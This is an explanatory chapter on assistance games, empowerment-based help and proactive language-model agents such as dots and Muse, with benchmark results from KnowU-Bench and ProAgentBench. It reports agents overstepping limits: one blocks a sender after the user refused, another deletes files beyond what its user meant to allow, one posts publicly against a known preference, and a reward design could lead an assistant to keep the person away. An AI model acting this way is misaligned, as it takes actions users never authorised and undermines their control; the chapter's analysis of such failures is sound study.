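Most of the assistants described so far infer a goal in one step and act on it in another, and their designers add rules about when to ask, wait or give way. An assistance game models these decisions as a single problem, in which a person and an assistant share one objective that only the person knows at the start. An assistant trained to do well in such a game should learn to be cautious about the goal without a separate rule.

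### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a person and a robot. Fern and colleagues had described a related model in 2014, which treats the person as part of the robot's surroundings. In the 2016 version the person is a second player, who can choose actions partly to teach the robot. The game consists of:

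- the possible situations, s, and a rule for how actions change them
- the person's possible actions, h, and the robot's, r
- the possible objectives, θ, with a prior probability for each that both players know
- a reward, R(s, h, r; θ), which depends on the objective
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Chance picks θ at the start, and only the person sees it. At each step, both players act and see what the other did. The same reward counts for both, so they do best with strategies that maximise the average value of

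Σ γ^t × R(s_t, h_t, r_t; θ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot can base its actions on only the current situation and its posterior over θ. Computing the best strategy is still hard, because the robot has to consider how each action might change what it learns later.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The objective θ is the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot watches the person make two items, then makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one. Fifty of each is worth 50 points whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90 × θ. If the robot's average estimate of θ is 0.52, paperclips are probably worth more than staples, but making only paperclips would earn 46.8 points on average, less than the 50 from making both. The robot should hedge by making 50 of each until its estimate rises above about 0.56.

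The person also has a reason to act differently when the robot is watching. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person working alone would make two staples, for 1.02 points. If the robot expects people to act that way, it can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It then assumes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 points, but the robot infers that they value the two equally and makes 50 of each, for 50 points.

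Goal inference is still difficult in this game. The robot gives no probability to an objective missing from its prior, and it needs assumptions about how people act, because behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes. The best pair of strategies also requires both players to coordinate in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. θ never changes, so the definition doesn't cover people who change their minds.

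### Building a house from an unseen plan

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with around ten possible objectives or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a much larger game, based on the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and only the person can see the plan. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Each correct placement or break earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

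Under this scoring, waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose the assistant is 30% sure that a block belongs in a particular spot. Placing it immediately loses 0.4 points on average. If the person's next move will settle the question, the assistant can wait and place the block only if it belongs, for an average gain of 0.3. Placing the block now and breaking it if it's wrong would also gain 0.3, but seven times in ten the assistant would need an extra move to break it. At 60%, placing the block first would take fewer moves on average than waiting, because mistakes in this game are so easy to undo. While it waits, the assistant can do work that requires little knowledge of the plan, such as digging the foundation.

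Corrections are useful because they are evidence about the person's plan. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the walls should be four blocks high and a 30% chance that they should be three, so it builds the fourth row. The person then breaks one block in that row. If 40% of people who wanted three rows would do this, but only 2% of people who wanted four would, the probability of three rows rises from 30% to about 90%. The assistant should then break the rest of the row without waiting for the person to correct each block.

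### Why ordinary training produced an idle assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that lead to higher rewards. The assistant learned to build little or nothing, because most of the blocks it placed or broke early in training were wrong. The reward was also noisy, because it included points from the person's actions and because even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes lost a point.

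AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, but an assistant isn't told which blocks will score or what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to estimate four things from everything that has happened so far: which actions look promising for the assistant, how many points are still to come, which block belongs at each location, and what the person will do next.

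The program then searches as follows:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well in the search so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new situation and the expected points. If the network gives stone a 70% probability at some location, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points.
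4. It continues from the new situation until it reaches one it hasn't considered, estimates the remaining points there, and updates its averages.

After many rounds, the search favours the actions it has tried most often. The network updates its prediction of the plan after each simulated move by the person, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

The researchers tested each assistant with a simulated person on houses it hadn't seen in training:

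| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

After training, AssistanceZero did just as well with the search turned off, using only the network's suggested actions. The search therefore seems to matter mainly for training the network. In a separate test, a version without memory contributed nothing useful, presumably because it couldn't combine evidence from the person's earlier moves.

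The best version of PPO had an extra incentive to place correct blocks, and its reward counted only the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that counting only the assistant's actions could be dangerous. With a shared reward, it doesn't matter who places a correct block. If only the assistant's blocks count, it can't earn reward for any block the person places, so it could benefit from keeping the person away from the house. The researchers didn't report seeing this. The share of the house built by the assistant, which they used as a measure of success, would be a bad training target for the same reason.

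### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant needs thousands of practice games, so it has to train with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Two had learned to maximise the reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five real people building houses in 18 sessions. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The last three combined imitation with a search for actions that would earn reward.

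The table gives the better-predicting version of each kind where there were several. The second column shows the typical probability that the model assigned to what a real person did when building alone. (These are geometric means calculated from the paper's error measure, assuming natural logarithms.)

| Simulated person | Probability of the real action | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
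|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 in 200,000 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 1 in 940 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1 in 6.6 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1 in 7.2 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built about three times as much as real people in the first three minutes and predicted people's actions very poorly. The PPO model included some randomness to approximate the Boltzmann model, but it predicted worst. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding search made its speed realistic and reduced its accuracy only slightly.

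The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with models that combined imitation and search did best overall. An assistant that has practised only with near-perfect builders has had little chance to learn what a real person's hesitation or misplaced block means.

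### Results with people

The main comparison used an assistant trained with the combined model. In simulation, it cut the person's actions from 245 to 179 and built about 26% of the house. An assistant that predicted the person's next action, much as autocomplete does, cut the person's actions only to 240. It did no better, at 241, after further training to imitate the experienced human helper.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from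 corrections, breaking similar blocks after they had broken one or two wrong ones.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to help real people without seeing their plans. It is weaker evidence against imitation in general, because the imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from. A wrong block in the game also takes only one action to remove, so the study doesn't show how well the same training would work where mistakes are hard to reverse.

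### Making sure the person can correct the robot

Learning from corrections helps only if the person can take an action that the robot will interpret correctly. In the block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, someone who wants the square has no such action if the robot starts more than two-thirds sure that they want the L. Suppose the robot is 80% sure and two blocks are already stacked. The square needs two more at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top.

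Ordinary inference assumes that people act as if they were alone. Someone who wants the square has to add a side block, while someone who wants the L can start with either block and will choose the side half the time. After a side block, the probability of the square is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33%

The robot still considers the L more likely, so it completes the L by putting a block on top. If the person starts with the top block instead, the robot completes the L with a side block.

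The paper's solution is a robot that assumes people choose their actions with its response in mind. It imagines a person dealing with an ordinary robot that sometimes slips. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, so the best possible score is 2. If the ordinary robot chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the average scores are:

| Person's goal | Side block first | Top block first |
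|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L does better by starting with the top block, because that removes any doubt about the goal. The new robot can therefore take a side block as a sign that the person wants the square. If the person is perfectly rational, the probability of the square rises to 100%, however low it started.

The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies if each goal has its own best signals, which no other goal shares, and sending them does not reduce what the pair can achieve. Both players must also know the robot's prior, and the person must be perfectly rational and understand how the robot will interpret each action. The signal is weaker when the person is less rational. By the paper's formulas, a side block would raise the robot's probability for the square from 20% to 95% if the person's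 β were 10, but only to 31% if it were 1.

The paper tests the method only in calculations, with no human participants, and real people might not signal at all. If everyone acted as if they were alone, half of those who wanted the L would start with a side block and get a square. If 80% of people wanted the L, the new robot would then build the wrong structure 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary one. The paper argues that the new robot's greater responsiveness gives people more control even when its assumptions about them are wrong. In this example, someone who got a square by mistake could learn to start with the top block next time, whereas someone who wants a square from the ordinary robot can't get one whatever they do.

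### Keeping options open instead of guessing

Another way to help is to skip goal inference and make it easier for people to reach whatever outcome they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens. For a person in situation s it is

E(s) = the maximum of I(A; S | s)

A is a sequence of the person's actions and S is the situation it leads to. I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about S from knowing A, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. When each sequence has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach.

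In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. Opening B and C lets the person stay or go to either of two places, so their empowerment rises from 0 to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well doesn't raise it further. The robot doesn't have to know where the person wants to go.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks trapped a person and the assistant could move them. The table shows how often the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps when they succeeded:

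| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Goal inference, true goal missing from a short list | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate goal | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

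Goal inference was faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When it wasn't, the assistant sometimes put a block on the person's goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both were stuck. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

They also tested a simplified measure with 20 people playing the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. The program estimated how widely the craft's position could vary after random actions, and added a bonus for wider variation to the ordinary reward for landing correctly. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with an assistant trained with the bonus and 17% of the time with one trained without it. The assistant trained with the bonus kept the craft steadier, but players said this gave them less control over the side thrusters.

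The same experiment shows that rewarding empowerment can lead an assistant to help with the wrong thing. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the assistant concentrated on hovering and stopped players from landing. A hovering craft is easy to control and can still go almost anywhere, but the player wants to land, which means giving up those options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more serious example. An assistant shouldn't discourage a family from having a child just because they would then have fewer choices of where to go on holiday.

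Myers and colleagues use a version called effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves rather than on everything they could do. If someone is equally likely to choose either of two doors that lead to different rooms, their choice carries 1 bit of information about where they will end up. If a robot brings them to the kitchen whichever door they choose, it carries none. If they choose the left door nine times in ten, it carries about 0.47 bits, even though both rooms are still available.

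They proved a link between this measure and how well people achieve their objectives:

average reward ≥ (e ÷ β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.718 and β is the rationality parameter. The result assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that every situation is reachable, and that people's possible objectives are spread evenly over all situations. It holds on average across those objectives, including many that nobody has, so it doesn't guarantee help with a particular person's objective.

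In Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen, their assistant outscored the alternatives in all three layouts. In the most cramped layout it scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random and 39.2 for one that tried to infer the reward. The partner was a program that imitated people, and no real people took part.

### Stopping where the programmer has a choice

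In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Their assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. For each training example, they took a partly written program and found the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a probability above a set threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 50%, the first two together have a probability of 86% and all three have 43%, so the assistant trains on the first two.

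Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit:

| | Trained to stop at choices | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

When asked which assistant they would rather use, 78% of people chose the trained one. They preferred it even though these figures imply that they accepted fewer of its suggestions (about 17 each, compared with about 21 from the other), and mostly shorter ones. More than nine in ten of each assistant's suggestions were still unwanted. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the stopping rule, because the other assistant had no extra training of any kind.

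This method still relies on some inference. The assistant never names a goal, but it has to predict what the programmer will type, so someone with an unusual plan may get conventional suggestions. The participants were solving short competition-style problems, where much of the code follows familiar patterns.

### Who gains control

Giving one person more control can take it away from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to small simulated grids in which an assistant helped a user. They measured how often the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts:

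| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows weren't statistically significant. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because it calculated the user's options as if the bystander moved at random.

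Maximising empowerment caused its own problems. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. It had no information about what the bystander wanted and no reason to move.

The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts in which helping only the user had reduced the bystander's control. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. The researchers chose to weight both people equally, and the calculation provides no basis for preferring equal weights to any others.

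## Language-model assistants that act unprompted

An assistant built on a language model infers what someone wants from their email, messages, calendar or screen, often together with a record of what they did before. A kitchen robot infers it from physical actions, such as taking out forks. The assistant can also act on its guess in more ways, such as sending an email, buying something, moving a meeting or blocking a phone number. Many of these actions affect other people, which can make mistakes harder to undo. If the robot fetches the wrong plate, someone can put it back, but if the assistant sends a client the wrong invoice, the client may already have read it by the time someone corrects the mistake.

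The evidence is harder to interpret too. In Puig and colleagues' apartments, the helper drew conclusions from the character's own actions, but other people write much of what is in an inbox. If a supplier emails every customer a reminder to renew their contract by Friday, the reminder shows what the supplier wants, not whether the user plans to renew. A language model usually doesn't weigh such evidence with Bayes' rule. It reads everything as text and writes a suggestion, so there may be no posterior to compare with a threshold unless the designers add one, as PRISM's did.

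### Dots and Muse

OpenAI's early product of this kind was Pulse, which made suggestions to ChatGPT users based on their conversations and connected apps. OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* that users might get tips for a project they had already completed. This is another example of the fixed-goal problem, since old messages about a project look the same whether or not the project is over.

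On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The dot has its own computer in the cloud and brings results back for review. A month later, OpenAI began a test in which dots text users in the United States with updates that may be relevant to them.

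A dot also looks for work nobody has given it. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of "proactive research", in which an idle dot reads the user's connected apps with tools that can't change anything. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

Meta launched a rival called Muse the same month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that remembers what matters to a person, makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details the person mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggest a dinner party menu, and recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.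 The Sentinel asks the person for permission when needed.

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Conversations and connected apps | Conversations, connected apps and remembered details |
| What it does alone | Reads connected apps, looks for ways to help, works on goals within limits the user sets | Makes suggestions and plans, browses, fills in forms, continues tasks after the user closes the app |
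| What needs approval | Sensitive actions | Sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something |

The information on approval for dots comes from *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI also separates access from authority in ChatGPT generally. A user connects an account, and separate settings determine when ChatGPT can read from it or act in it (OpenAI, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*). If a task reaches an action that requires approval, it pauses until the user has reviewed the action (OpenAI, *Connected apps on ChatGPT*). Users of Muse can likewise let it read their mail but not send any.

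Mistakes in read-only research do little harm, so a dot can reasonably investigate goals its user is fairly unlikely to have, but a wrong email does more damage. It is hard to decide what counts as sensitive. Meta says that Muse can negotiate on a person's behalf, for example to get a higher price for a car. While negotiating, it could reveal the lowest price its user would accept long before there is a sale to approve, and nobody can take that information back. The Sentinel would have to recognise the problem in an ordinary-looking message. Meta's page gives no figures for how often the Sentinel gets such decisions wrong, or how often people want Muse's suggestions.

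The favourable early impressions in *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) are those of one enthusiastic user. Siegler received daily messages from such agents that were worth having, including reminders of deadlines buried in emails and links to earlier messages that would have taken many minutes to find. Siegler also thinks that many people don't know what to ask an assistant for, so one that waits for requests will mostly go unused. However, Siegler warns that too many suggestions, or ones that reveal how much the agent knows, could lead people to turn it off.

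### Testing assistants on recorded work

To measure how good an assistant's suggestions are, researchers need a record of when people wanted help and when they didn't. Lu and colleagues built an influential one in 2024, ProactiveBench, which PRISM's designers later used. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mixture of real and synthetic material containing 6,790 events. Lu and colleagues trained one model to judge offers of help and used its judgements to improve a second model that made the offers. This second model reached an F1 score of 66.5%.

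To get data entirely from real work, Tang and colleagues recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, taking a screenshot every second and starting a new event whenever the person changed application. Software removed sensitive material, and the volunteers decided what the researchers could keep. Of the 28,528 events, 7,222 involved a language model, most often because the person was looking something up. The researchers treat these as the moments when the person needed help.

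An assistant in this test first predicts from the preceding activity whether the person needs help. If it predicts that they do, it then predicts what kind of help they need and what they would have asked. The researchers compare its answer with the question the person put to the chatbot. An assistant that offered help at every event in the full recording would catch every opportunity, but only 25% of its offers would be wanted, for an F1 of 40%.

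Real requests for help also come in clusters. The researchers measured this with

B = (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between one use of a language model and the next, and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how much they vary. B is −1 if the gaps are all equal and close to 0 if the uses occur at random. For the real users it was 0.787, which means that σ was more than eight times μ. They asked several questions in quick succession and then none for a long time. When the researchers gave a language model the same possible moments and let it decide when to use an AI, B was only 0.166, and σ was about 1.4 times μ. An assistant trained on invented users may therefore expect people to need it at fairly regular intervals and interrupt them during long stretches when they don't.

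The experiments support this. Models trained on the real recordings did substantially better than models trained on synthetic ones. Information about the person's earlier activity and long-term habits also improved predictions. The events that explained a request were often not the ones just before it.

Using a chatbot is an imperfect sign of wanting unprompted help. Someone may have been stuck for ten minutes without thinking to ask an AI, and the test would penalise an assistant that stepped in. Someone else may enjoy working out how to phrase a question and dislike an assistant stepping in before they finish. The recordings also can't show how people would have reacted to an offer of help, because nobody made one.

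### Testing what the assistant does next

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant carries out helpful actions and whether it stops when the user says no. The assistant operates a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. The phone belongs to one of four invented people: a researcher, a developer, a student or a grandmother. Each person's profile lists their preferences and habits, such as turning off the morning alarm on Friday nights.

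The assistant can't see the profile, so it has to infer the person's habits from a log of what they have done, where and when. About one entry in five is irrelevant, such as an accidental tap or a scam message. Another language model, GPT-4o, plays the user. It can see the profile and answers the assistant's questions.

The test has 192 tasks. In 42 the user gives a clear instruction, and in 86 a vague one, such as "order lunch for me today". In the other 64, the user asks for nothing, and the assistant has to decide from the time, the place and the state of the phone whether to act, ask or stay silent. These 64 tasks are 16 situations, each repeated with all four people, so the assistant may need to help one person and stay silent with another in the same situation.

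A program checks facts such as which alarm the assistant set or whether it kept going after a refusal. For matters such as the tone of a message, a language model acts as judge. The score is

S = λ × S_rule + (1 − λ) × S_judge

where λ is the weight of the program's checks in that task. An assistant passes only if S is above 0.99. If the two parts count equally and the assistant satisfies every rule but gets 0.8 from the judge, its score is 0.9 and it fails. This strictness partly explains why Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only 44% of the vague requests, even though its average score on them was 0.79.

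Chen and colleagues tested 11 models. The table shows the share of tasks that six of them passed, combining the paper's easy and hard tasks:

| Model | Clear instruction | Vague request | No request | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 44% | 69% | 60% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 79% | 30% | 63% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79% | 28% | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48% | 14% | 63% | 38% |
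| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 5% | 66% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55% | 20% | 19% | 27% |

The test dates from April 2026 and doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, the newer model that dots run on, so the scores don't show how well the latest assistants would do.

The column for tasks with no request is misleading by itself, because an assistant that never did anything would pass the many tasks that called for silence. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that failed nearly all the vague requests, came second there. Chen and colleagues therefore also report separate rates for acting, staying silent and stopping after a refusal when each was the right choice. Qwen3.5-397B acted on 31.8% of the occasions when the user would have wanted help, stayed silent on 73.7% of those when it should have, and stopped after 75.0% of refusals. It passed 63% of the tasks only because most of them called for restraint. Claude Sonnet 4.6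 acted on 70.8% of the occasions when it should have, the highest rate of any model.

Claude's errors mostly went the other way. It failed 20 of the 64 tasks. In 12 of these it intervened when it had no reason to, in four it did nothing when it should have helped, in three it had trouble operating the phone, and in one it carried on after a refusal. In one of the paper's examples of needless intervention, an assistant opened a shopping app and browsed, although nothing suggested that the user wanted to buy anything. In an example of missed help, the assistant did nothing, although the grandmother usually checked the Beijing weather at about 8:10 a.m.

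On the vague requests, 32 of Claude's 48 failures came from not asking enough questions. In one run that the paper describes, a user asked the assistant to remove the clothes they didn't like from their shopping cart, but the log contained too little about their taste. The assistant should have asked, but it kept browsing the cart. Asking more questions doesn't guarantee a better result, however. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many as Claude, which averaged 0.4 per task, and still passed fewer of these tasks.

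Even Qwen3.5-122B, the model that stopped most reliably after a refusal, did so only 83.3% of the time. The percentages are based on few cases, because a case counts only if the assistant asks first and the user says no.

### What the scores leave out

Chen and colleagues checked their scoring by having four human experts rate 26 runs. The experts' ratings were closer to the combined score than to the score from the program's checks alone, which is some reassurance about the language-model judge. But the experts were rating help given to invented people. An expert who thinks a message to a student's mother sounds suitably affectionate may be wrong about what a real student would send.

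The simulated user is also unusually cooperative. It answers every question in keeping with its profile, and the score doesn't account for annoyance. A language model wrote the profiles and then used them to write the logs. People reviewed the logs, but the habits in them may still be tidier than real ones, and Tang and colleagues' finding about clusters is a reason to suspect this.

Small differences between models don't mean much either. Three small models each scored 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points higher when irrelevant entries were added to their full logs. Irrelevant entries shouldn't help, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

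The scores also do not reflect how serious a mistake is. Opening a shopping app for no reason and cutting the user off from a friend each count as one failed task. Two assistants with the same pass rate could therefore differ greatly in how often they make the second kind of mistake, which someone would want to know before giving an assistant access to their phone.

### The message from Bob

The assistant that cut off a possible friend is one of the paper's examples. It was working on the developer's phone, and the run went as follows:

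1. A text arrived from an unknown number: "Hi, this is Bob, my new number."
2. The assistant inferred that the user might want to update Bob's entry in the contacts, which is a plausible guess.
3. The developer had no habit of saving numbers in this way, so under the benchmark's rules the assistant should have stayed silent. It asked whether it should act.
4. The user explicitly said no.
5. The assistant decided that the message was spam, labelled the sender accordingly and blocked the number.

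The question was unnecessary but did little harm, and it gave the user a chance to stop the assistant. The assistant failed in how it responded to the refusal. It should have left the message alone, whatever it believed about Bob.

Inferring goals without any notion of permission can lead to this result. Suppose an assistant gives a 70% probability to the user wanting to save the number, 20% to wanting to block it and 10% to wanting nothing done. The user says no to saving it. If the assistant treats the reply only as evidence against the first goal, it rules that goal out and rescales the other two. The probability that the user wants to block the number rises to 67%, so blocking becomes the most likely goal only because the user refused something else. The language model may not have reasoned this way, but after the user rejected one action, it did move to another that nobody had mentioned.

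A better model of the user would help a little. Someone who thought the message was spam would probably mention it, so a plain "no" is more likely to come from someone who wants nothing done. But the assistant shouldn't have to get this inference right. The user has refused an offer to act on the message, so the assistant should at least ask before taking a different action on it.

Wrongly blocking a sender is also particularly harmful. If the message was genuine, Bob's later messages won't get through, and the user may not find out why. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant blocked the sender of a suspicious text and reported the conversation as spam, and Chen and colleagues count this as a success. They suggest that the assistant on the developer's phone, which also blocked an unknown number, had overgeneralised from cases that looked similar.

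### A correct guess is not permission

An assistant can fail by misjudging what the user wants or, separately, by doing something the user hasn't authorised. In the case of the forgotten invoice, the tester's dot guessed correctly that he wanted to be paid. If it had sent the invoice without asking, it would still have been right about that, but it would have made a decision that belonged to him. He might have wanted to add another article first, or have agreed with the editor to wait until the next month.

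Better inference doesn't close this gap. Suppose a wrongly sent invoice would cost the user an hour and a question takes ten seconds. By the calculation for choosing between acting and asking, an assistant that is 99.9% sure should send the invoice without asking, since the threshold is 99.7%. But if the user has told it only to draft invoices, sending one would be an override however sure the assistant was. Permission limits which actions the assistant can choose from:

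best action = the action in A with the highest expected benefit

where A contains only the actions the user has allowed, plus asking and doing nothing. Probabilities and costs determine the choice within A, but a high probability can't add anything to it.

A fixed limit on what an assistant may do without permission protects the user even when the assistant misjudges the benefit of acting. There is a case for letting a large enough benefit outweigh a lack of permission. If a bill is due in five minutes, the user is on a plane and the penalty is large, many people would be glad if their assistant paid, even if they had never authorised payments. But the assistant has to estimate the benefit itself, and the estimate may be wrong in exactly the cases where it is most likely to act. In KnowU-Bench, unwarranted interventions made up most of Claude's failures when there was no request. Users who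 care about late bills can keep the benefit and still make the decision themselves by adding a standing permission, such as paying bills under a certain amount on the day they are due.

Habits are a harder case because they are good evidence of a person's goal but don't show that the person wants someone else to do the job. In KnowU-Bench, a habit in the user's profile can justify acting without being asked. If someone deletes old screenshots every Tuesday afternoon, the assistant may do it for them. But they may look through the pictures first and keep a few, so an assistant that correctly learned to delete only screenshots more than 30 days old could still delete one they would have kept. A high score on such tasks therefore shows that an assistant recognises routines, but is weaker evidence of whether people want to hand those routines over.

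Giving an agent access to something doesn't give it permission to act on it, which is why OpenAI and Meta let users set access and permission separately. Agents have sometimes gone well beyond what their users meant to allow. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions a Meta employee whose agent deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email.

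Even with permission to act, an assistant can get the goal wrong. In one KnowU-Bench run, the user asked for a post about a successful server upgrade. The assistant wrote the post and published it to everyone, although this user normally posts only to followers. It had understood the subject but missed a preference it could have found in the log. Asking whether to limit the post to followers, as usual, would have taken a few seconds.

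### When nobody corrects the assistant

These safeguards depend on users noticing mistakes. Meta gives users a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and they can tell it to forget things. OpenAI asked Pulse users to say what they wanted to see, so that later suggestions would improve. If people don't read the record or don't reply, a wrong assumption remains, and the assistant may become more confident in it.

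Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that one of the user's friends is a vegetarian, because the user mentioned it once, two years ago. It mentions this in a dinner plan, and the user doesn't object. If the user would object to 30% of wrong assumptions and never to a right one, the probability becomes

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 68%

That is a reasonable increase. After five dinner plans without an objection, the same calculation gives 90%, but it treats each silence as independent evidence. If the user never reads that line of the plan, all five silences have the same cause and the probability should still be 60%. An assistant that expected people to correct every mistake would do even worse, becoming certain after the first dinner.

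Approval has the same weakness. If someone taps "approve" on an invoice without opening it, the assistant has permission to send it but hasn't learned whether the amount is right. If it took the approval as proof that its guess was right, it would repeat the Lumière experts' mistake.

The simulated user in KnowU-Bench speaks only when the assistant asks something, so the benchmark can't measure whether people would interrupt to correct a wrong assumption or approve an action without reading it. An assistant that asks few questions gets few corrections, much as it would from an inattentive person, but researchers can still see the mistake in the final score. At home, nobody may notice the mistake until a friend arrives for a meal and the expected steak is missing.

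Designers can make an assistant's wrong assumptions easier to spot by having it state them when it asks for approval. A user who sees "Send the invoice?" may say yes without checking the details. "Send an invoice for two articles at last year's rate?" lets the user check the number of articles and the rate. Longer requests take more time to read, so the assistant should include only the assumptions it is least sure of and those that would do the most harm if wrong.

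Siegler expects that as people come to trust their assistants, they will let them do certain tasks automatically, and says many early adopters already do. This saves time, but each approval people give up is one less chance to notice that the assistant has misunderstood them.

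## Studies of programmers and writers with unprompted assistants

Several research groups have studied how much unprompted help annoys real programmers and writers, which simulated users can't show. Their assistants monitored a program or draft as the person wrote it, inferred what the person needed and offered it without being asked. Most could only make suggestions, but one could also edit the person's work.

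### How often to make suggestions

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment in which 65 students did Python programming tasks for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made unprompted suggestions. Both assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared beside the code as one-line summaries, such as a bug to fix or a test to add, which students could expand, copy or delete. The assistant never changed the code on its own.

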